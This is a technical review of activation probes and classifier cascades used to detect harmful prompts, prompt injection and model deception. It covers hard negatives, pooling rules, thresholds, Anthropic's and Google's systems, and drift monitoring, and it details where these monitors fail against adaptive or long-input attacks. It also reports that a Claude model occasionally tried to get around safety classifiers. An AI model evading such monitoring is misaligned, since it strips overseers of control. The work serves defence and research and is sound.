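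*Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline et al., 2025) varied the topics of the harmful prompts but took all the benign ones from Alpaca. It trained 55 probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each subcategory of harm, such as employment scams or weapons. Each probe had 10 harmful and 10 benign prompts, with a tenth of the data kept for testing. Average test accuracy was 90%. To test the probes on new data, it used the highest of the 55 scores to classify 100 HarmBench prompts and 100 school maths problems. Accuracy averaged 65%, compared with 50% for calling everything benign.

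The 55 weight vectors pointed in almost the same direction. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of their total squared length. Shah and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness subspace is nearly one-dimensional. But every probe had Alpaca as its benign class, so the shared direction could also be the difference in style between Alpaca and the harmful dataset. The probes' poor accuracy on new data fits the style explanation better.

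Variety can also be expensive. Kramár and colleagues deliberately left long inputs out of their training data because of the computing cost.

### Matched hard negatives

Suppose a developer has a training set of 500 harmful prompts, all blunt, and 500 benign prompts, all polite. A second training set of the same size has 250 prompts of each kind: harmful and blunt, harmful and polite, benign and blunt, and benign and polite.

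| | Confounded set: blunt | Confounded set: polite | Balanced set: blunt | Balanced set: polite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 500 | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| Benign | 0 | 500 | 250 | 250 |

In the confounded set, style predicts the label perfectly, and collecting another 5,000 prompts of the same two kinds would not change that. In the balanced set, half the prompts in each style are harmful, so style alone does not help predict the label.

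In the earlier toy example, the first entry of an activation records phrasing and the second records content. Difference in means on the confounded data gave the direction (2, 1), which misclassified the two combinations missing from that data. In the balanced set, the class averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the direction is (0, 1), which classifies all four combinations correctly.

The number of prompts needed in the empty cells depends on the fitting rule. Difference in means classifies all four kinds correctly only if at least 188 of the 500 prompts in each class have the other class's usual style. A maximum-margin rule needs just one prompt in each empty cell, because the margin depends on where the prompts lie, not how many there are. Real activations are noisier and would require more prompts, but a lightly penalised logistic regression should still benefit more from a few counterexamples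 than difference in means does.

Hard negatives add only blunt, benign prompts. Unless the developer also adds polite, harmful prompts, every polite prompt in the training data is still benign, and difference in means still misses polite attacks in the toy case.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* tested matched negatives on six open models acting as agents. The original training data had thousands of attacks in six formats, but its benign examples came from other points in the same conversations. The study added two kinds of matched negative: a clean twin, which is the same point in the same task without the injection, and a look-alike, which puts a harmless notice inside the attack's formatting. The table gives the median share of harmless cases flagged in familiar applications, with the same classifier and threshold throughout.

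| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| With clean examples from other positions | 45% | 94% | 80% |
| With clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| With look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| With clean twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% | 26% |

Adding clean data from the wrong positions helped little, much as expected from the two-by-two table. Clean twins mainly removed the position shortcut, and look-alikes mainly removed the formatting shortcut. Only roughly 450 to 580 attacks per model received a twin and a look-alike, compared with 12,000 to 19,000 original negatives.

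The full version of the training set also included attacks written as plain text, so that formatting alone would not indicate an attack. Probes trained on it ranked real attacks above their clean twins with a median AUC of 0.98 in familiar applications, compared with 0.92 for the same classifier on the original data. The probes may partly be detecting strings such as bank account numbers, because the benchmark reuses one attacker account per application. Training on the same data also reduced the share of look-alikes that a word-count classifier flagged from 81% to 4%.

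The new probes kept their low false alarm rates in new applications but missed more attacks. At the default threshold they flagged 58% of plain-text attacks, compared with 95% for the standard probe, although they were better at ranking those attacks above their clean twins. The improvement carried over only partly to other attack formats. In familiar applications, the new probes flagged 49% of harmless notices in two formats for which they had seen no look-alikes, compared with 11% in the format they had trained on.

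*PIDS-Bench* (2026) found a more severe limit. It added 419 benign prompts with security-related wording to the training data of two prompt injection classifiers, which were small language models with all their weights trained, not probes. It then measured false positives on two sets of new hard negatives, one written for the benchmark in much the same way as the added prompts and one drawn from public datasets.

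| Classifier | Benchmark's own hard negatives: before, after | Hard negatives from public datasets: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 48.1%, 0.1% | 31.4%, 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | 48.4%, 1.2% | 46.1%, 39.0% |

Using 100, 200 or 300 hard negatives instead of 419 did not systematically change the results on public data. The additions had probably taught the classifiers to recognise only one kind of hard negative. A developer should therefore take hard negatives from several sources, preferably including the product's own false alarms, and hold out at least one source to check whether the benefit carries over. *PIDS-Bench* did not test additions drawn from the public datasets, so it does not show whether such a mixture would work.

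### Style rewrites

A developer can also reword existing prompts to fill in missing combinations of class and style. If both classes appear in the same styles and in the same proportions, style no longer predicts the label.

Rewrites may also protect against styles that are absent from training. Under the earlier approximation, style k adds a vector δₖ to every activation, and training on that style gives the probe a reason to keep w·δₖ small. If a new style adds

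δ = a₁δ₁ + … + a_kδ_k + r

where r is the part that no combination of the training styles can produce, then the score moves by approximately w·r. Four very different styles are therefore likely to give better protection than four similar ones. An attacker, however, is free to look for a style with a large r. Difference in means benefits only from the removal of the link between style and label.

The best-known test concerns deception by the model, not harmful content in a prompt. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) had four Gemma 3 models answer 1,000 factual questions, once when told to be honest and once when told to give a false answer. Linear probes on the last token of the answer separated the two cases with AUCs of at least 0.998.

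Kumar then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's or a sarcastic one, and applied the probes without retraining. Average AUC fell to 0.65 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.76 for the 4-billion, 0.61 for the 12-billion and 0.49 for the 27-billion. For two of the models, Kumar then added answers in four of the styles to the probes' training data and tested on the other four styles. AUC rose to 0.98 for both models.

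Most of that recovery did not come from the added styles. In the second experiment, a probe trained without them also did far better than the equivalent probe in the first.

| Average AUC on the four styles held out of training | 4 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no added styles | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Second experiment, no added styles | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Second experiment, with added styles | 0.98 | 0.98 |

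For the larger model, Kumar attributes the difference between the first two rows to the change from layer 27 to layer 34. The change of layer would then account for about 0.44 of the total gain and the added styles for 0.06. Kumar re-selected the layer during the augmented training, so the styled data may have helped mainly by helping to select a better layer. If so, a developer could get much of the benefit by using varied data to choose the layer, which takes less work than building a new training set.

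It is also unclear whether these probes detect deception. In 29% to 41% of the cases labelled deceptive, the model gave the correct answer despite its instruction to lie. In the two models Kumar checked, the probes separated these cases from honest ones as well as they separated real lies from honest ones. The probes may have learned to recognise the instruction, and the added styles may have taught them to recognise it in more settings. Probes also transferred poorly between kinds of deception. On the largest model, probes trained without added styles on one of three deception datasets had AUCs between 0.15 and 0.77 on the other two.

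A developer can use the same procedure for content detection by rewording harmful and benign prompts in several styles, choosing the layer and training on some of those styles, and testing on styles left out of both steps. The numbers carry over less readily because Kumar's styles changed the model's own answers, whereas a content detector classifies text that an attacker has written. Rewording harmful prompts can also make their labels wrong, so Karne's reworded requests, which automated graders checked for remaining harm, are closer to what such a training set would need.

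### Reweighting groups

If some of the four cells have few prompts, a developer can give those prompts more weight. The standard version of this idea comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), which minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

choose w to minimise the maximum over g of R_g(w)

where R_g is the average loss in group g, for instance harmful prompts in a polite style. This protects against any change in the proportions of the groups, because the average loss of a mixture can't exceed the loss of its worst group.

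Suppose one probe misclassifies 2% of 900 familiar prompts and 60% of 100 unusual ones, while another misclassifies 10% of each group. The first has a lower average error (7.8% versus 10%), but the second would be the better choice if attackers can make the unusual prompts common, because its worst-group error is 10% rather than 60%.

Reweighting can't supply examples for an empty cell, and it has little effect when the classifier fits every group perfectly. The 2019 paper found that large neural networks needed strong regularisation, such as a heavy penalty on large weights, before good worst-group results in training carried over to new data. Probes are simpler, but one with 4,096 weights trained on a few hundred prompts has the same problem. With almost no penalty, it approaches the same widest-margin direction however the developer reweights the prompts.

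*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposed a method that needs fewer group labels. It trains a network on all the data, then replaces the final linear layer with a new one fitted on a small set in which every group is equally common. The idea is that the network has already learned the useful features and only its last layer overweights the shortcuts. According to *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), this method compares well with worst-group training, which needs group labels for the whole training set.

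A linear probe on a frozen language model is already a last layer, so the equivalent of last-layer retraining is to fit the whole probe on a small balanced set. Results elsewhere suggest that the gains may be modest. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found on medical data that the method could improve the worst group's accuracy but remained susceptible to shortcuts. For malicious prompts, reweighting was among the seven repairs that did not close Fomin's gap.

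### Restricting the probe to a subspace

A developer can also prevent the probe from using certain directions instead of changing the data. One way to find candidate directions is principal component analysis. It finds the direction along which the training activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The developer keeps some of these directions, called components, and fits the probe on them alone.

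Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, applied this to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, again to detect deception. Their probes used activations averaged over the model's response. They trained the probes on role-playing scenarios and tested them on three other datasets, two about insider trading and one about sandbagging, where a model deliberately hides a capability.

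To find out how much selecting components could improve transfer, they chose components using labelled test-domain data. They started with none and repeatedly added whichever of the first 100 components most improved AUC on part of the target dataset, then measured AUC on the rest. They fitted the probe's weights only on the role-playing data. The search kept only 8 to 15 components on average.

| Probe | AUC on insider trading reports | AUC on sandbagging |
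|---|---|---|
| Role-playing data, all features | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-playing data, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-playing data, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Target data, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The third dataset was less informative because the ordinary probe already had an AUC of 0.874 on it.

A few components can thus account for most of the transfer, but simple rules didn't find them. On the two harder datasets, choosing the components with the most variance worked much worse than the search. Those with the largest weights in the original probe transferred about as badly as the full set of features. Even choosing the components with the largest weights in a probe trained on the target labels gave an AUC below 0.5 on sandbagging. One likely reason is that a component can separate the classes in both datasets but in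 opposite directions, so its weight from the training data has the wrong sign for the target data.

Yoo and Skapars also tried choosing components without target data. For each component, they showed a language model the eight training examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The model described the contrast and rated how likely it was to generalise. The 19 components that got the top rating in two runs closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the search on insider trading reports, and 25% on sandbagging. This method may work for content detection, since a component that contrasts questions with commands is easy to recognise as stylistic. But the evidence comes from one model and one training dataset.

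With several labelled datasets, a developer could instead run the search within the training data, treating each dataset in turn as the target and keeping the components that help on most of them. Yoo and Skapars had only one source dataset, so they couldn't test this. Invariant risk minimisation has a similar aim, and a few source datasets may be too few for either method.

If style and content are completely confounded in the training set, no choice of components can separate them. In the toy example, the confounded set contains only the activations (2, 1) and (−2, −1), so all the variation lies along one component that mixes style with content. The balanced set has two components, style with a variance of 4 and content with a variance of 1. The developer can keep the content component, but ranking by variance would select style instead.

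### Refitting with a few target examples

Fitting a new probe only on a small labelled sample of the new data is risky, because a few dozen prompts can't determine thousands of weights. *Project and Probe* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) first uses the old data to reduce the number of weights.

1. On the old data, find the direction that best predicts the label. Then find the best one at right angles to it, and continue until there are d directions.
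2. Score each new example along these d directions, and fit a small linear classifier on the d scores using only the new labels.

They prove that, with high probability and up to constants, the classifier's loss on the new data exceeds that of the best linear one by at most

‖(I − Π_d)w*‖ + (√d + B√log(1/ε)) / √M

where w* is the best weight vector for the new data, Π_d projects onto the d directions, M is the number of new examples, B is a bound on the loss and ε is the chance that the bound fails. The first term is the part of w* that the chosen directions miss, and it shrinks as d grows. The second is the cost of estimating d weights from M examples. With 64 examples, √d/√M is 0.25 for four directions and 8 for 4,096, which makes the bound useless.

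The more severe the shift, the more directions and labels are needed. With 4 to 256 target examples, Chen and colleagues report gains of 5% to 15% over earlier methods such as an ordinary linear probe. Their experiments used image datasets, so the size of the gain may not carry over to prompts.

The method can exploit shortcuts as well as avoid them. If politeness has become a sign of an attack, the second step can reverse the weight on politeness. This improves accuracy on current traffic, but the step has to be repeated when attackers change style again.

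### Retraining as attacks change

Piet and colleagues tested repeated retraining on their timestamped jailbreaks and benign requests from 2023. Their main detector was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with all its weights trained, not a probe. They compared a detector trained once, on the first month, with two versions retrained every week. One version used correct labels for everything that had arrived, while the other used the detector's own predictions and needed human labels only for the first month.

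At a false positive rate of 0.1%, recall on this dataset over the whole period was 95.8% without retraining and 99.7% with weekly retraining, whether the labels came from humans or from the detector itself. Piet and colleagues attribute the success of the detector's own labels to the jailbreaks changing slowly enough that it could label most new ones correctly.

The result depends on how much human-labelled data the detector starts with. With one week of human labels instead of a month, recall at a 0.3% false positive rate was 95.5% without retraining, 97.3% with retraining on the detector's own labels, and 99.8% with retraining on correct labels. When the detector was retrained on its own labels monthly instead of weekly, recall was 95.6%, almost no better than without retraining.

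The closest comparison to a probe is a classifier trained on top of a frozen 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Recall is measured at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Detector | No retraining | Own labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights trained | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Classifier on a frozen model | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

When retrained on correct labels, the frozen model's classifier did as well as the much more expensive detector. When retrained on its own labels, it did slightly worse than without retraining, though a difference of 0.8 points from a single run could be chance. If any detector labels its own training data, an attack that it misses enters the next training set as a benign example. Training all the weights may compensate for this by changing the features, which a probe can't do. A developer who retrains a probe should therefore budget for human labels.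 Labelling only the prompts that the detector is least sure of would be cheaper, but Piet and colleagues tested such selection only with the detector's own labels, where it reduced recall.

Retraining a detector on labels it assigned itself also does little against an abrupt change. On two kinds of automatically generated attack absent from the data, the retrained detector caught 10% and 14% of the prompts that had produced harmful output. A second system caught 51% and 79%. It extracts the suspected jailbreak wording from a prompt, combines it with ten known harmful requests, and checks how many kinds of harmful answer a small model gives. This takes too much computation to run on every request, so Piet and colleagues apply it only when the model's reply to the request already looks harmful. They suggest analysts could add the new attacks it finds to the main detector's training set.

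## Setting thresholds and scoring long inputs in deployment

Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its probe has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. The probe flags 90 harmful requests and about 5,000 benign ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. In general,

share of flags that are correct = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of requests that are harmful, R is recall and F is the false positive rate. Raising recall to 100% would hardly change the result. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

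The harm done by 5,000 false alarms depends on what a flag triggers. If the service refuses every flagged request, it turns away 5,000 people with legitimate questions. If a flag just sends the request to a second, more accurate classifier, the false alarms only add some computation. A developer therefore has to decide what a flag will do before choosing a threshold.

### Weighted errors

Kramár and colleagues built probes for Google DeepMind that read requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, and look for people seeking help with cyberattacks. They set each probe's threshold by trying different values on labelled validation data and keeping the one with the lowest weighted error. Their reported test errors match the formula

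weighted error = (50A + 2H + 5M) / 57

where A is the average false positive rate on ordinary traffic, H is the same for hard negatives (harmless security questions, for instance), and M is the average share of attacks missed. Under these weights, missing ten percentage points more attacks is as bad as flagging one point more of ordinary traffic.

The weights apply to error rates, so how much a single error counts depends on how common attacks are. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, there are 9,999 benign requests for each attack. Weighting the benign error rate ten times as heavily as the missed-attack rate then makes one missed attack count as much as about 1,000 false alarms. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, the figure is about 100. A developer can also decide how many false alarms a missed attack is worth and derive the weights from that.

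Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes missed too many attacks. The table shows the effect on the probe design they eventually selected.

| | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Benign multi-turn security conversations flagged | 1.6% | 11.5% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
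| Multi-turn attacks missed | 39.4% | 26.3% |
| Weighted error of the probe | 0.88% | 2.64% |
| Weighted error of Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier | 1.32% | 2.04% |

The weights determine which classifier looks better. The probe beats Gemini 2.5 Flash when misses have a weight of 1 but loses to it when they have a weight of 5. A small weighted error can also be misleading, since a filter that never flagged anything would have a weighted error of only 8.8% with a weight of 5 for misses.

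### Data for setting the threshold

Developers shouldn't set the threshold on training prompts, because these tend to get more extreme scores than new prompts. If they tune it on validation data from the same source as the test data, the test shows only how well the threshold works on that kind of data, and thresholds often fail to carry over to other datasets.

Kramár and colleagues therefore used three different distributions of ordinary traffic. The training prompts came from one Google product and the validation and test prompts from another, with only non-coding prompts in the validation set and only coding prompts in the test set. Their paper is less clear about the other kinds of input. According to one table, the validation data contained only short prompts, but another table lists validation examples of long inputs, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks. If they used those examples to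 set thresholds, the tests on long inputs and jailbreaks were easier than they appear.

The validation set also has to be large. If a threshold flags 0.1% of 10,000 benign prompts, that estimate is based on only ten flagged prompts, so the actual false positive rate could easily be 0.05% or 0.18%.

### Pooling the scores of many tokens

A probe can score every token in an input, and a pooling rule turns those scores into one. The simplest rule is to take the mean. Suppose a request has 10,000 tokens, including a harmful passage of 50 tokens that score 4 each, and the remaining tokens score −1. The mean is

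(50 · 4 − 9,950 · 1) / 10,000 = −0.975

A completely benign request would score −1, so the harmful passage makes almost no difference, and a threshold of zero misses it. Averaging over every run of ten consecutive tokens and taking the highest average gives a score of 4, which is easy to detect.

Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely on long inputs, because every window is another chance to exceed the threshold. If a benign window has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100,000 independent windows is

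1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 63%

For a prompt with 100 windows it is only 0.1%. Real windows overlap and cover related text, so the chance rises with length more slowly than this.

To keep the false positive rate at 1% for an input with 100,000 independent windows, each window can have only about a 1 in 10 million chance of a false positive. If the scores of benign windows follow a normal distribution, the threshold has to rise from 4.3 to 5.2 standard deviations above their average. Applying the higher threshold to every input would lower recall on short ones, so a developer could apply it only to long inputs.

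Another rule is the exponential moving average, which updates a running score at each token:

e_j = α · s_j + (1 − α) · e_(j−1)

where s_j is the score of token j. The final score is the highest value that e_j reaches. Kramár and colleagues use α = 0.5, which gives the last four tokens 94% of the weight. After a long run of tokens that score −1, a single token with a score of 4 raises the running score to 1.5, which is a false alarm at a threshold of zero. The average over ten tokens would reach only −0.5, and it would take three such tokens in the same window to push it above zero.

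Attention pooling takes a weighted average in which the probe learns how much weight to give each token. This works well unless the input is very long. Suppose the probe gives each harmful token in the example 100 times the weight of an ordinary one. The pooled score for 10,000 tokens is then 0.67, so the probe catches the request. If the same 50 harmful tokens appear in a million-token input, the ordinary tokens outweigh them and the score is again −0.975.

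Kramár and colleagues selected a design that combines several of these ideas. It passes each activation through a small neural network, takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens, and uses the highest average. The neural network makes the probe non-linear.

### The Gemini study

The long benign inputs in the Gemini study averaged over 900,000 tokens, most of them program code. Only one probe in the table was trained on long inputs.

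| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Long ordinary inputs flagged | Benign multi-turn security conversations flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 63.32% | 70.48% | 0.5% | 8.20% | 6.18% |
| Linear, exponential average | 1.73% | 5.41% | 2.95% | 13.55% | 75.41% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 35.91% | 2.40% | 0.0% | 3.28% | 3.53% |
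| Selected non-linear probe | 3.03% | 26.25% | 2.41% | 1.23% | 11.48% | 2.64% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 1.34% | 29.34% | 3.33% | 1.17% | 4.92% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 13.51% | 8.74% | 0.7% | 19.67% | 2.04% |

The two linear probes share a design and training method but pool scores differently at test time. Switching from the mean to the exponential average cut the miss rate from 99.13% to 1.73% on long attacks and from 70.48% to 2.95% on known jailbreaks. But the probe then flagged 75.41% of benign multi-turn conversations about security (probably 46 of 61, since all the reported rates on that set are multiples of 1/61). The exponential-average probe's weighted error is 8.63%, barely better than the 8.8% for never flagging anything.

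A higher threshold doesn't solve this problem. When misses had a weight of 1, the linear probe with exponential averaging flagged 4.2% of long ordinary inputs instead of 13.55%, but it still flagged 67% of benign multi-turn conversations. It caught 87% of multi-turn attacks at the same threshold, so its scores separated attacks from benign conversations poorly.

Training the attention probe on long inputs reduced the share of long attacks it missed from 88% to 1%, but cost 22 times as much as training on short inputs, mainly because the activations are so large. For a model with 4,096 entries per activation, stored at two bytes each, the activations for a million-token input take up about 8 gigabytes at a single layer, so the training set doesn't fit in the accelerators' memory. The selected probe came close to the same weighted error when trained only on short inputs, so its pooling rule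 is a much cheaper solution.

The linear probes might have done better with different training settings. On public datasets with an open model, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUC of 0.81, while logistic regression in earlier work reached at least 0.94. They attribute the gap to settings tuned for larger probes. But poor training probably doesn't explain the failure on long attacks, because the attention probe missed 88% of those too.

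No design did best on every kind of shift, and multi-turn attacks remained difficult for the probes with low false positive rates. Only 41 of the 3,175 examples in the reported training mixture were multi-turn attacks, so training on more of them might help.

Kramár and colleagues also tested the classifiers on automatically rewritten attacks, which they call adaptive red teaming. The selected probe missed 42% of these attacks, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%, and the linear probe with exponential averaging missed 14%. The final test set contained one rewrite per attack, made without feedback from the classifier being tested, so an attacker who can keep trying should succeed more often. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

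### Cascades

A cascade runs the probe on every request and sends some to a more compute-intensive classifier. In Kramár and colleagues' version, the probe has two thresholds. The cascade allows requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model.

The method for choosing thresholds sorts labelled requests by probe score and starts by sending them all to the language model. It then moves requests back to the probe, which passes the lowest-scoring ones and flags the highest-scoring ones. Each step takes requests from whichever end of the list adds the least error per language-model call saved. This gives the lowest error for each number of language-model calls. The lowest error overall uses one fixed pair of thresholds, but some other points on the curve require choosing at random between two pairs. That is risky for a safety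 filter because an attacker can resubmit a request until the random choice is favourable.

In the Gemini study, a cascade of the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than either one alone, at about one-fiftieth the cost of using Flash on everything. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the error ranges are wide and most overlap. Kramár and colleagues also swept the thresholds on the test data, which tends to make the best point look better than it is, although they don't consider this a problem because they varied only one parameter. The best cascade sends 8% of requests to Flash according to the main text, but about 3% according to an appendix.

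A cascade can greatly reduce the false alarms that low base rates cause. In the earlier example, the probe flagged 90 harmful requests and 5,000 benign ones. Suppose a second classifier confirms 95% of the harmful ones and clears 98% of the benign ones. That leaves about 86 correct flags and 100 false alarms, so the share of flags that are correct rises from under 2% to 46%. The second classifier may do worse in practice, because the benign requests that the probe flags are probably harder than average for other classifiers too.

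The ten harmful requests that the probe didn't flag never reach the second classifier, so the cascade's recall can't exceed the probe's. A first-stage threshold should therefore be low, because false alarms at that stage only add computation and the second classifier can't recover requests the probe missed.

### Anthropic's production system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic built to keep its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its predecessor, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate text classifiers for the user's request and the model's reply. The new system judges each reply together with the request, since a reply can look harmless on its own. It scores the reply as the model generates it and can stop it partway through.

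The first stage is a linear probe on the activations of all layers, joined into one vector. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 entries per activation, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

Training such a probe is difficult because the labels apply to whole conversations. A conversation labelled harmful may begin with a long harmless passage, and ordinary training would push the probe to score that passage as partly harmful. Cunningham and colleagues make two changes. They average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, and they weight the penalty at each position t by

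exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_k / τ)

where z_t is the averaged score, the sum runs over all positions k, and τ is 1 in their experiments. A position with a score of 3 therefore counts about 148 times as much as one with a score of −2. The probe can give the harmless beginning a low score at almost no cost, while a high score anywhere in a harmless conversation brings a large penalty. Once the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token average because it needs to store only one number.

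Both changes made the probe more accurate on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers, people paid to look for jailbreaks. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public chatbot dataset, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Probes on fewer layers did worse. The probe nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, though it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions.

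Cunningham and colleagues' probe also used an exponential average but did not have the false alarm problem seen in the Gemini study. Their training method is a likely reason, because it penalises brief spikes in the score, whereas Kramár and colleagues trained a mean-pooled probe and changed the pooling afterwards. Reading every layer may also have helped. Cunningham and colleagues' test was also easier, because they cut inputs to at most 20,000 tokens, which leaves far fewer chances for a false alarm than 900,000.

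The production version guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the final score is

0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score

The probe's score is still used at this stage because the probe and the text classifier make different mistakes. Combining their scores worked better than combining those of two text classifiers, which were more closely correlated.

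In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on live traffic in a shadow deployment, which records a system's decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05% of requests.

| System | Computing cost relative to the first | Refusals in production | High-risk attacks found | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 |
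| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Cascade with a linear probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 |

(A high-risk attack is one that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.)

The probe's clearest benefit is that it reduces computation. Cunningham and colleagues compare the refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the 2025 system, but their own implementation of that design refused only 0.073% of requests. The cascade of two text classifiers refused slightly fewer requests than the cascade with a probe.

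The evidence that the newest system is harder to break is weaker because it rests on a single successful attack. At the oldest system's rate, red-teamers would have found about 3.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 attempts. If attacks turn up independently, they would find one or none about 12% of the time at that rate. The systems also guarded different models, and the two cascades faced a revised set of questions and rewards. In an estimated 1,736 hours, no one in the programme found an attack on the newest system that answered all eight questions in enough detail. Experts outside the programme did find such attacks on the cascade of two text classifiers.

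Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the software surrounding a classifier could let attacks through no matter how accurate the classifier was, so they recommend testing the deployed system end to end.

### Probes in later system cards

Developers describe their safeguards in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. *Section 3*, a third-party summary of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, lists probes that monitor three categories of cyber misuse. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, the security company NeuralTrust describes a cascade like the one above, in which a probe reads activations on all traffic and sends flagged conversations to a language-model classifier.

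thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the new model's classifiers trigger 85% less often than those of Claude Fable 5, an earlier Anthropic model. That doesn't necessarily mean they detect misuse more accurately. NeuralTrust reports that Anthropic also changed its policy to let users look for vulnerabilities in source code, but not in compiled programs. This is a concept shift, so some flags that were once correct would now be false alarms.

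Text that evades a classifier can come from the model as well as from users. Anthropic reports that monitoring of Opus 5 inside the company caught occasional attempts by the model to get around safety classifiers.

### Noticing drift

Labels for live traffic usually arrive late or not at all, so a developer may not notice that a filter has become less accurate. The filter's scores are available immediately, and a change in their distribution can be a warning. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested this approach on four text classifiers. It uses only scores, so it would also work with a probe.

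The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample from normal operation. It computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

D = maximum over s of |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)|

where F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. If 30% of recent scores are above 0.5 but only 2% of the reference scores are, D is at least 0.28. To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of benign prompts, recorded the highest D in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values.

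In 800 test runs, the stream switched abruptly from benign prompts to mostly harmful ones. In 86.8% of runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the switch and raised none on a matching stream with no switch. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of about 40 prompts after the switch.

A real increase in attacks would be much harder to detect. If harmful requests went from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, D would change by less than 0.001. Leong's alarm thresholds for one classifier were 0.19 and 0.29, depending on the size of the reference sample. Attacks that the classifier misses are even harder to detect, because their scores look like those of benign requests. When Leong streamed 22 prompts altered to get past one of the classifiers, the monitor failed to detect them from that classifier's scores in 38 of 40 runs.

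Methods that accumulate small deviations over time are more sensitive than the sliding window. In a simulation, one such method, CUSUM, took about 930 prompts to detect a stream in which 4% of prompts were shifted, while the sliding window could detect a shift only when it affected at least 20% of prompts. But CUSUM's false alarm rate on mixed benign traffic was 6.6% in one run and close to 100% in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two results.

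Score monitoring is therefore better suited to detecting changes in ordinary traffic, which can raise the false positive rate. The reference sample still has to resemble real use. When Leong calibrated the monitor on one kind of benign prompt and then ran it on a mixture that included code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations, its false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixture lowered it to 2.6%.

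### Adapting the threshold

After an alarm, a developer has to decide whether to move the classifier's threshold. Leong tested an automatic method based on conformal prediction, which uses labelled calibration examples to decide which labels are plausible for a new input. The plausible labels should include the correct one 90% of the time, a rate called coverage. If both labels are plausible, or neither is, the classifier abstains.

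Coverage can fall when the data shift, so Leong reweighted the calibration examples to resemble the new traffic. This is the standard correction for covariate shift, and Leong estimated the weights with a logistic regression that separates old inputs from new ones. For three of the four classifiers, the correction had almost no effect and gave no warning that it had failed. The regression separated old from new almost perfectly, so every calibration example scored as very unlike the new traffic and received the same minimum weight. Equal weights leave the calibration sample unchanged.

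Reducing the classifiers' internal representations to 32 principal components before estimating the weights raised coverage on a set of real jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, a classifier from Google. These results are hard to apply to live traffic because the calibration examples were all benign and the new ones were all harmful. The correction assumes that only the inputs change, but here the labels changed too.

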